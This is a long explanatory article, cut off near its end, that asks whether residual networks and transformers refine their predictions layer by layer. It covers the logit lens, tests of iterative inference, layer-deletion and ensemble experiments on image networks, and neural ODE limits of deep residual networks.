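# Do residual networks refine their answers layer by layer, and when does that picture fail?

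## What does it mean for a network to refine its answer layer by layer?

A residual network is a neural network whose layers add to a running vector instead of replacing it. The design spread through image recognition in 2015 and 2016, when it made networks of a hundred or more layers trainable, and the transformers behind today's language models also use it. Researchers often describe this process as iterative refinement, in which the early layers form a rough draft of the answer and every later layer improves it. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed this idea for image networks in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016). In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist decoded the intermediate states of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and described the later layers as "refining these guesses". If an intermediate state really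 is a draft, anyone with access to the model's internals can decode it and watch the answer form.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its task is to predict the next one. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at one token position. Each layer computes an update and adds it:

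$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_l$ is the state that layer $l$ receives, $f_l(h_l)$ is the update, and $h_L$ is the final state after $L$ layers. In a transformer the update has two parts. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions (so $f_l$ really depends on the whole text so far), and an MLP, a small network that acts on each position separately, transforms the result. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the common pre-norm design:

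$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{norm}(h_l)), \quad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{norm}(h_l + a_l)), \quad f_l(h_l) = a_l + m_l$$

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. In a pre-norm model each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps growing. After the last layer the model normalises $h_L$ and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

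Three measures come up often. The loss is the penalty that training reduces. In a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero only when they match. It is not a distance, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. The first version of *interpreting GPT* pictured the model's guess travelling along a path toward the output, and nostalgebraist added a correction after readers pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance.

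That post introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's own last step to a state from the middle of the network:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$$

The model computes its output from $h_l$ plus the updates from all later layers. The logit lens leaves those updates out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting them to zero, and *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) states the same assumption. This approximation is reasonable if the remaining layers only refine the answer, but poor if they still have to produce it. Two later tools, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a linear or affine correction instead of zero.

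### Additive, but not linear

Applying the update equation over and over gives a tidy result:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l)$$

Authors often cite this sum as a reason to think that networks refine their answers layer by layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it under the heading "The Residual Stream and Iterative Refinement". *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, stating that the additive structure "ensures that information is preserved and incrementally refined across depth".

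A residual network's final state equals its first state plus all the layers' updates by construction, so this equation is not evidence about what training has put into the updates. The same equation holds for any list of vectors of the same dimension if we call the difference between each vector and the one before it an "update". An untrained network with random weights satisfies it. So does a network in which some layer discards the whole state $h$ and replaces it with $g(h)$, since that layer's update can be $f_l(h) = g(h) - h$.

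A second argument is based on linearity. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* disputes what people have since concluded from this. The stream is additive, which means only that each state is the sum of the embedding and the updates so far. Linearity would be a much stronger property. If the stream were linear, adding a vector $v$ to the state at some layer would shift the final state by a fixed matrix times $v$, whatever the text. Transformers lack this property because adding $v$ changes the input to every later sublayer, and so changes the updates they compute. The MLPs and the normalisation make the change non-linear, and attention complicates it further by drawing on other positions. Hewitt also observes that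 a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, since its last state is a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with weight one on the last and zero on the others.

A narrower claim by Elhage and colleagues still holds despite the objection. The stream does no processing of its own between layers, so a researcher can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to see how strongly the later layer responds to the earlier one's output, up to the rescaling by normalisation. This is useful for studying a connection between two layers, but it does not justify reading a middle state as if it were an output. Hewitt therefore wants the logit lens judged by its results, not by an appeal to the architecture.

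### Five tests of refinement

If the architecture cannot settle whether a network refines its answer, we have to measure it, but papers use the term "iterative inference" for several claims. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) uses it to mean that each layer moves the state toward lower loss by gradually shaping the next-token distribution. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) uses it to mean that the residual stream refines representations instead of learning entirely new ones. A network can fit one description and not the other, so it helps to consider the claims separately.

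*Descent* is the claim that, on average, each update points toward lower loss. We can test it by measuring the cosine between the update and the gradient of the loss with respect to the state. The gradient points toward higher loss, so the average cosine should be negative. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) derived this prediction in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, using the loss that would result from applying the final classifier to the current state. If a layer's average cosine is zero or positive, descent is false for that layer.

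*Convergence* means that the readouts, the token distributions that a lens produces from intermediate states, should get closer to the final output with depth, as measured by their KL divergence from it. A KL curve that stays flat for most of the network and then drops all at once counts against convergence, as does one that falls and then rises again.

*Shared coordinates* means that a direction in the stream represents the same thing at every layer. The logit lens depends on this because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, it assumes that a concept in the middle of the network already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This need not hold. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the vector at each layer, which would lose no information but would make the lens useless. The assumption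 is refuted if the state contains the answer but the model's own unembedding cannot recover it. Balef and colleagues report a case of this kind in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Decoders trained separately for each layer predicted well from early states, while the original decoder did much worse on the same states. Whether those models "converge" early therefore depends on which decoder one uses.

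*Similar steps* is the claim that neighbouring layers make small, nearly interchangeable updates. Lad and colleagues test it by deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours, and a large change in the output refutes it at that depth. Small updates alone are weaker evidence, because in a pre-norm model later layers change the direction of the residual stream less even before training. Csordás and colleagues explain that all sublayers start with outputs of the same expected size, while the stream grows with every addition.

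*Persistence*, finally, means that what a layer writes stays in the stream for later layers and for the output. Elhage and colleagues expected this by default, but they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase what other layers wrote. A negative cosine between a later update and an earlier one is the usual sign of erasure. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that when a layer erases or strengthens one feature and writes a new one in the same update, the cosine does not show the new feature.

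### Two networks with the same output

A toy example shows how much these tests can disagree. It leaves out normalisation, and its state has three coordinates that start at zero. The unembedding uses the first coordinate as the logit for token A and the second as the logit for token B, and ignores the third. The correct token is A.

Each of network P's three layers adds (1, 0, 0). In network Q, the first two layers each add (0, 0, 1), and the last adds $(1.5\,h_3,\ 0,\ -h_3)$, where $h_3$ is the current value of the third coordinate. Q stores information in the third coordinate, which the unembedding does not read, and the last layer uses it to update the first coordinate.

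| After layer | State of P | Lens probability of A in P | State of Q | Lens probability of A in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.73 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 0.88 | (0, 0, 2) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.95 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.95 |

P and Q produce indistinguishable outputs, and in both networks the final state is exactly the sum of the updates. P converges, but Q gives A a probability of 0.50 until its last layer, even though its second state already determines the answer. Q also fails on shared coordinates, since "A" lies along the third coordinate in the middle of the network and along the first at the end. Deleting any one layer of P lowers the probability of A only to 0.88. Deleting an early layer of Q lowers it to 0.82 and deleting the last lowers it to 0.50, so Q's steps are not interchangeable. Q also fails on persistence, because its last update erases the third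 coordinate and has a cosine of −0.55 with the update before it.

Descent is ambiguous because "the gradient of the loss" can mean two things. We can compute it by applying the unembedding to the current state, as if the network stopped there, or by backpropagating through the remaining layers. P scores −0.71 at every layer by both methods. Q scores 0, 0 and −0.59 by the first method, and −0.73, −0.73 and 0 by the second. So by the second method, the two layers of Q that contribute nothing readable descend slightly more directly than any layer of P. An update can point toward lower loss because it prepares for what later layers do, even when there is no draft answer to improve.

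Q also shows that the logit lens needs much more than linearity to work. Each of Q's layers either adds a constant or applies a fixed linear map, so Q has the strong property that real transformers lack, but the lens still reveals nothing in its middle states. Adding an extra (0, 0, 1) after the first layer moves the final state to (4.5, 0, 0), whereas carrying the addition forward unchanged would give (3, 0, 1). For the lens to work, the remaining layers would have to leave the readable coordinates roughly unchanged.

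### What else the layers could be doing

Q is a small example of multi-step composition, in which a later layer works on an intermediate result that an earlier layer produced. Curth and colleagues study short family stories that seem to require this. In one story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Gregory has a son called Jim, Jim has a brother Adrian, and Adrian has a brother Juan. The model must say how Juan is related to Kenneth. "Gregory is Kenneth's son" would be an intermediate result that helps the model reach "grandson" but is not an early version of that answer. If a model composes its answer in this way, readouts should stay uninformative until late, and the order of the layers should matter.

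The network might instead pass through distinct stages, where different ranges of layers do different jobs. Lad and colleagues propose four, from assembling word pieces into meaningful units in the first layers to sharpening the output distribution in the last. Layers would then take similar steps within a stage, but the similarity would break at its borders. This view is compatible with refinement, since in the second stage the network builds up features iteratively. Balef and colleagues similarly call iterative inference and the view of networks as specialised circuits "non-competing" hypotheses.

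A layer that erases what an earlier layer wrote is a more direct challenge to persistence. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, argue that many layers partly reverse the update of the layer just before them. They interpret this as one layer writing candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. Neighbouring updates should then have negative cosines, but negative cosines alone do not rule out refinement, because correcting a draft also means removing something. If three layers change the logit for A by 4, −1.5 and 0.5, each update opposes the one before, but the logit still gets closer to its final value of 3 at every layer.

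The remaining rival is the hardest to separate from refinement. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, substitute the update equation into itself, one block at a time. For a network of two blocks, in the notation used above, this gives:

$$h_2 = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1\big(h_0 + f_0(h_0)\big)$$

With two blocks, the input can go through or skip each one, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$. The paths would be separate terms in a sum only if the blocks were linear, so "ensemble" describes how the network behaves and is not a mathematical identity. On this view, the output resembles a vote among many fairly shallow networks, and deleting or reordering a few blocks does little harm because most of those networks remain intact. The refinement view predicts the same robustness,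 and Jastrzębski and colleagues trace both views to the same deletion and shuffling experiments.

Network P passes all five tests, even though none of its layers corrects anything. Each layer adds the same vector whatever state it receives, so P is literally a vote. To show that a layer improves a draft, an experimenter has to change the draft and see whether the layer's update changes in response.

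## What did the first experiments on image networks show?

Iterative refinement began as an attempt to explain why researchers could remove a layer from a trained image network and lose almost no accuracy. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber reported this result in *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015) for highway networks, which are closely related to residual networks. In a highway network, a learned gate decides how much of each feature to replace and how much to copy. They forced one layer at a time to copy its input. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, this made almost no difference for layers 15 to 45, so about 60% of the network was idle. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance.

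A year later Veit and colleagues found a similar tolerance in a residual network of 110 layers, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its layers form 54 blocks, each computing one update. To delete a block, they left out its update and passed the state on unchanged. Only deleting a block that shrinks the image lowered accuracy even modestly. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections, accuracy fell to chance.

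Deleting a layer from VGG severely disrupts every layer above it, but residual networks don't fail this way. The standard view of deep learning at the time was that each layer builds more abstract features from the previous layer's, which would make both kinds of network fail. Two explanations of why residual networks don't appeared in 2016, and they are still the main ones.

### One estimate per stage

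An image network usually has several stages. All states within a stage have the same shape, and between stages the network lowers the resolution and adds features. Greff and colleagues proposed that the level of abstraction changes only between stages. In their account, the first block of a stage roughly estimates a set of features, and the remaining blocks improve that estimate. Deleting a block would then make the next block's input less accurate without changing what it represents.

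They formalised "the same features" as a condition on the average error. Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ the value toward which that feature is converging. Averaged over images, the difference should be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

Subtracting the same condition for block $k-1$ leaves $\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - a_i^{k-1}] = 0$, so each block's update must average to zero over the data. Greff and colleagues checked this on a 50-layer network, using 5,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The mean error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and its standard deviation shrank from block to block. In the last stage the blocks underestimated the final values.

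This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody can observe $A_i$, so a test needs a stand-in, and the obvious one is the stage's own final output. The error after block $k$ is then minus the sum of the remaining updates. If those updates were independent noise with mean zero and variance 1, the error would have a standard deviation of 2 with four blocks to go, then 1.73, 1.41, 1 and finally 0, which looks like convergence although nothing has improved. Greff and colleagues also point out that batch normalisation, which recentres features using averages over many images, encourages zero-mean updates. Their measurement does rule out a steady drift, and the last stage shows that a network can fail this test. But the measurement cannot show that the estimate for any particular image gets better.

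The more concrete evidence is a visualisation of one filter over three consecutive blocks. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated it most were three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the top nine were reflections. This looks like a feature becoming more precise, but it is only one filter.

Greff and colleagues also found a task on which purely additive layers do poorly. In a small language model, two highway layers gave a perplexity of about 79 (lower is better), while four residual layers gave 91, barely better than the 93 of plain layers. They suggested that this task requires replacing some features entirely, which a gate can do easily.

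### Each update as a step down the loss

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave refinement a sharper meaning by connecting it to the loss. Write $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to a state $h$. If the update $f(h)$ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h + f(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + f(h)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)$$

The last term is negative when the update points away from the gradient, and then the loss falls. Applying the expansion at every block from $i$ onward gives

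$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} f_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j)$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, which it can do by making the dot products on the right negative. It should therefore favour blocks that act like steps of gradient descent on the state rather than the weights.

The argument depends on small updates, because the expansion drops every term of second order and above. For example, a one-dimensional state $h = 1$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2$ has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of 1. An update of −3 moves the state to −2 and raises the loss to 2, even though the update's dot product with the gradient is −3, which to first order implies a large decrease.

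Even with tiny updates, the expansion constrains only the sum. Terms of +0.2, −0.5 and −0.9 lower the loss by 1.2, just as three terms of −0.4 do. In any network whose states the classifier can take as input, the total change in loss equals the sum of the changes at each block, so a falling total is not evidence of a special mechanism. Training also does not directly minimize $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$ at a middle block. It adjusts that block according to its effect on the final loss, including its effect on what later blocks compute. In network Q of the previous section, for example, the first two layers prepared the answer while their own terms stayed at zero. Reducing the loss at a block and reducing the final loss are the same objective only for the last block, so the prediction is strongest there and weakens toward the input.

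The measurements follow roughly that pattern. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: the 110-layer network with 54 blocks in three stages, a wide network with 12 blocks, and two networks of their own design with 10 and 30 blocks. Their own two lack the extra convolutions that the others have between stages. The average cosine between update and gradient was negative at every block and more negative at higher blocks, reaching about −0.1 at the last block of the 110-layer network.

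An average cosine of −0.1 between the last block's update and the loss gradient is a real effect. A state in that network's last stage has 4,096 components, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. The negative sign means that the update tends to lower the loss. But an update with a cosine of −0.1 has only 1% of its squared length along the gradient, and the other 99% has no first-order effect on the loss.

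Results for the early blocks are also harder to interpret. The final classifier accepts only states with the shape of the last stage, so a gradient for blocks in earlier stages has to pass through the remaining layers. Q's preparatory layers scored well by that method too. The last stage gives clearer evidence because Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the classifier directly to each state there. In that stage, the cosine stayed negative throughout training, and accuracy rose very gradually from block to block.

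### Early blocks build, late blocks adjust

Jastrzębski and colleagues attributed refinement to only some blocks. They compared the length of each update with the length of the state it modifies. In the two networks without extra convolutions between stages, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as the state itself, and later blocks changed the state far less. Deleting one of those first blocks, especially the very first, destroyed accuracy, while deleting most later ones had little effect. Both effects were much milder in the 110-layer and wide networks. Their explanation is that new features have to be formed somewhere, either in the convolutions between stages or, in networks without them, in the early blocks. The small-update assumption therefore fails in the blocks that seem least like refinement.

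The last five blocks of the 110-layer network barely changed overall accuracy. They mainly affected borderline images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. Each block corrected a good share of the borderline images it received, but somewhat raised the loss on images that were already classified correctly. Loss on the training images kept falling, but loss on the test images rose after the last block.

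Any small update, even a random one, can flip only predictions close to the decision boundary, so the size of the updates explains why the flips were concentrated on borderline images. But most of the flips corrected wrong predictions, which still needs an explanation.

### Repeating and sharing blocks

A truly iterative procedure applies the same function repeatedly. Jastrzębski and colleagues tried to make their trained 110-layer network do this by applying its last block 20 more times, but the activations exploded. After they scaled down the block's output, the extra steps reduced the training loss from 0.0012 to 0.001 and raised accuracy on borderline test images from 43% to 53%. There were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images out of 10,000, and the test loss went up.

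In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) repeated the experiment without the scaling, on six 101-layer networks. Intermediate readouts approached the final answer smoothly, and deleting any block except the first made a negligible difference, so by those measures the networks looked iterative. But when they applied the last block of a stage up to 16 more times, the error rose in every stage. A method that corrects an estimate should slow down near the answer and then stay there. These networks seemed to approach the answer at a steady speed and continue past it, as network P of the previous section would with its fixed updates. Scaling the block down, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did, would shorten each step past the answer, so their modest success is compatible with this explanation.

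Sharing weights during training is a gentler test because the blocks can adapt to being reused. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, had observed that a residual network whose blocks share weights is exactly a recurrent network, one that applies a single function repeatedly. They reported that sharing kept most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jastrzębski and colleagues disagreed. When they shared every block from the fifth onward in each stage of the 110-layer network, activations exploded at the start of training, and the result generalised worse than an ordinary 38-layer network with as many parameters. They could repair much of this by giving each repetition its own batch normalisation, with a small initial scale:

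| Network | Parameters | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 182 layers, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, unshared | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the shared 110-layer network recovers a little under half of the unshared one's advantage over the 38-layer network, and on CIFAR-100 it recovers none. Liao and Poggio, too, needed separate normalisation statistics for each step, so in both studies the successful "repeated" block was a slightly different function each time.

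Lippl and colleagues then tested whether more iteration would help. They pushed the blocks of a stage toward similar weights by mixing their gradients during training, and the error rose consistently as they mixed the gradients more strongly. Constraining the blocks so that applying them repeatedly would converge to a fixed point also almost always raised the error. Such convergence does not seem to be what makes residual networks accurate, at least on these classification tasks.

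### The ensemble account

Veit and colleagues interpreted the deletion results differently, by counting the paths through each network. Their residual network has 54 blocks and therefore $2^{54}$ paths, and deleting any one block leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

The number of paths that pass through exactly $k$ blocks is $\binom{54}{k}$, so path lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on 27, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To find out which lengths matter for training, Veit and colleagues picked $k$ blocks at random and sent the gradient backward through those blocks' updates and through the skip connections of all the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each length. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as $k$ grew. They then multiplied the gradient at each length by the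 number of paths of that length and found that almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

The split into paths is exact for gradients but only an analogy for the network's output. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final state with respect to the first is a product of factors $(I + J_l)$, where $J_l$ is the derivative of block $l$'s update, and multiplying out the product gives one term per path. A reviewer for the NIPS 2016 conference, where the work appeared, suggested that the ensemble might exist in this sense. The finding is therefore well supported for training signals, but it does not show that long chains of computation are unimportant when the trained network classifies an image.

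As a check, Veit and colleagues retrained the network with 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which centres the path lengths on 11.5. The error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%, so the network does not need its longest paths during training. This is consistent with refinement, since blocks that improve a shared estimate should also learn to work when some of the others are missing.

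Their other experiments damaged the trained network more heavily. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs, the way a committee loses quality as members leave. With ten blocks gone the error was around 20%, more than three times the original, and with 20 gone performance collapsed. The paths account for some of this. After $d$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is

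$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

Deleting one of the 54 blocks leaves intact 91% of the paths that pass through 5 blocks and half of those that pass through 27. Deleting ten blocks leaves 34% of the 5-block paths but only 1.5% of the 17-block paths. Short paths are much more likely to survive, as Veit and colleagues stress, but ten deletions break nearly all of the longer "effective" paths.

### What could separate the two accounts?

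Most of this evidence fits both accounts. Committee members trained to classify well would also push the loss down, so negative cosines don't distinguish between the two. Another NIPS reviewer suggested a simpler explanation for the deletion results, that each update is small compared with the sum of all of them, and added that the experiments never excluded an "echo chamber" in which every member votes the same way. Recent pruning work supports the point about size. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) looked for layers whose output is nearly identical to their input. Without retraining, they could remove 20% of the 40 blocks of DINOv2, a large image model, at a relative accuracy loss below 1%. It helps to choose which blocks to remove and to have plenty of them. When researchers removed a random third of the blocks of the smaller ViT-B in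 *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024), accuracy fell almost to zero.

Deleting a block does the most harm when it is the first block or lies at a border between stages, where Greff and colleagues expected new features to form. Path-counting alone doesn't predict this, because every deletion removes exactly half the paths. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the first block similarly indispensable in vision transformers, as did Belrose and colleagues in a language model. A block's importance also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset individual blocks of trained residual networks to their initial random weights. Many blocks that were expendable on CIFAR-10 became sensitive to this reset on ImageNet,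 especially in smaller networks. Some of residual networks' robustness to deletion may come from having more blocks than an easy task needs.

Width can replace much of a residual network's depth, which supports the ensemble view. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), Abdi and Nahavandi put several update functions side by side in each block. These functions all read the same state, so none can correct another in the same block. They report that a 14-layer network with ten functions per block reached 6.42% error on CIFAR-10. A 110-layer residual network with the same 1.7 million parameters reached 6.61%, or 6.37% in an improved version. This is hard to explain if refinement needs a long series of corrections. But an 8-layer version with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%, so some of the computation has to happen in sequence.

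Reordering the layers is another test, since pure votes would give the same result in any order. Swapping some blocks does limited damage, but when Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, ran the layers of ordinary vision transformers in fully random order, ImageNet accuracy fell from above 80% to below 1%. Further training with shuffled layers brought ViT-B/16 back to 63% in random order but lowered its accuracy in the normal order from 83% to 75%. The retrained layers adjusted their output to their position, so they were not adding fixed votes.

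The most direct test is to disturb the state and see whether later layers compensate. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this with vision transformers in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* and found that, after small perturbations, the states moved back toward a direction typical of the image's class. They also trained a substitute for DINOv2 that repeats two distinct blocks to reproduce every intermediate state, and it kept 96% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet. In DINOv2 itself, they could swap layers within a phase, or group of similar layers, without loss, but inserting a layer from another phase made the model collapse. These results are close to Greff and colleagues' proposal that layers repeatedly work on one representation, with abrupt changes between stages. However, a vision transformer's states keep the same shape throughout, so the borders between phases must come from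 training.

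## When do many layers behave like one smooth process?

If neighbouring layers take small and similar steps, a very deep network might follow a continuous process, with each layer as one point along the way. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes such a process by giving the direction and speed of change at every moment. Since 2018, many researchers have treated residual networks as approximations to a "neural ODE", in which a neural network computes that direction and speed. This claim is much stricter than the claim that neighbouring layers take similar steps, and it holds only under conditions that we can check.

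### From layers to a differential equation

Let $t$ measure depth, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and let the state $x$ change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, t)$$

Over a short time $1/L$, the state changes by about $1/L$ times its current rate of change. Euler's method solves the equation approximately by repeating that step $L$ times:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{1}{L} f(h_l, l/L)$$

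This is the residual update with a factor of $1/L$ in front. For example, if $dx/dt = -x$ and $x$ starts at 1, each step multiplies the state by $1 - 1/L$, so the network's output is $(1 - 1/L)^L$. The output is 0.25 with 2 layers, 0.316 with 4 and 0.349 with 10, while the exact solution is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368. The error is roughly $0.18/L$.

Without the factor of $1/L$, extra layers would run the process for longer instead of approximating the same process more closely. For example, if every layer removed half of the state regardless of depth, 2, 4 and 10 layers would leave about 0.25, 0.06 and 0.001 of it.

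The limit also requires the weights to vary smoothly with depth, so that neighbouring layers apply nearly the same function. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose each layer has a single weight $\theta$ and adds $\theta^2/L$, and the weights alternate between 1 and −1. Since $\theta^2$ is always 1, the network adds exactly 1 in total. To get an ODE from it, we can slide each weight gradually into the next. The weight then passes through zero between layers, the average of $\theta^2$ is only 1/3, and the ODE adds 1/3 at any depth. (A different equation, $dx/dt = 1$, reproduces this network perfectly. The example therefore rules out reading the equation off the weights, but not every smooth description of the states.)

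Crossing paths are a clearer sign of failure. Two solutions of a well-behaved ODE cannot meet, because the state and time together determine everything that follows. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer networks on single numbers. The paths were smooth and stayed apart when the target was $x^2/2$, but crossed when it was $-x^2/2$. The second function reverses the order of positive numbers, which no one-dimensional ODE can do, though in more dimensions paths can go around each other.

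### Steps that add up and steps that cancel

Training normally starts from independent random weights, which do not vary smoothly with depth. Suppose each of 100 layers adds a number of size 0.01. The total is 1 in size if all the numbers have the same sign, but typically only about 0.1 if the signs are random and independent, because the typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of layers. For a typical total of 1, each layer has to add ±0.1, which is $1/\sqrt{L}$ for $L = 100$ layers.

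Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, proved this for a broad class of residual networks before training. With independent weights, a scaling factor much larger than $1/\sqrt{L}$ makes the states explode, and a much smaller one leaves the output almost equal to the input. At $1/\sqrt{L}$, the limit is a stochastic differential equation, whose solutions are continuous but jagged, like the path of a particle in Brownian motion. The randomness comes from drawing the weights, so a given network always sends the same input along the same path. With the factor $1/L$, the limit is a non-trivial ODE only if the initial weights are correlated across layers.

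### What training does to the weights

Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, measured trained weights in networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and found three different outcomes. In fully connected networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the weights became a smooth function of depth. They were also smaller in deeper networks, so tanh received inputs closer to zero, where it is almost linear. The limit is therefore a linear ODE rather than the neural ODE that researchers had assumed.

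With ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero, the weights had a smooth part and an irregular part. Removing the irregular part raised the training loss about tenfold, so it helped the network fit the data. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with up to 121 updates, the largest weights hardly shrank with depth and most of the others were small. Neither an ODE nor a stochastic differential equation describes the limit in that case. This pattern may be related to the many expendable blocks in such networks. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), a follow-up, again finds that the limit can be an ODE, a stochastic equation or neither.

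Weights that start out smooth across layers can stay smooth during training. Sander and colleagues proved this for networks with linear updates, assuming that the initial loss is small and that the initial weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most a constant divided by $L$. Neighbouring layers then have similar states and receive similar gradients, so training changes their weights in nearly the same way. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, extended the result to nonlinear networks with a smooth activation function and the factor $1/L$. Their theorem covers any fixed training time, but its bound on the difference between neighbouring layers grows exponentially with that time. The difference grew much more slowly in their experiments. They also proved that the weights stay smooth however long training continues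 if the network is wide enough and the targets are small enough.

They then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the factor $1/L$ and judged by eye whether the weights were smooth. GELU is a smooth approximation to ReLU.

| Activation | Initial weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Smooth after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 80.5% | 79.9% | Yes |
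| GELU | Independent | 89.8% | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 97.4% | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 98.4% | 88.4% | No |

Networks that started with independent weights never became smooth during training, and with ReLU, even those that started smooth lost their smoothness. The only smooth network in the table was also the least accurate, even on the training images.

The factor $1/L$ doesn't cause that. Sander and colleagues added it to a standard 101-layer network and got 77.9% on ImageNet, against 77.8% without it. They also tried to save memory by running Euler's method backwards from the final state to recover the earlier ones, which works if the steps are small enough. This failed when they applied it to a 23-block stage of the 101-layer network while training on ImageNet. It worked when they took a network with shared weights, expanded it to 100 blocks per stage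 and then let the weights differ, which raised accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%. So it is possible to build networks that behave much more like an ODE, but ordinary training at ordinary depths doesn't seem to produce them.

### Does smoothness cost variety?

Engineers have a practical reason to care about these factors. They would like to tune the learning rate on a shallow model and reuse it on a deep one, which requires training to behave similarly at both depths. Two groups studied the rule

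$$h_{l+1} = h_l + L^{-\alpha} f_l(h_l)$$

and came to opposite conclusions about $\alpha$.

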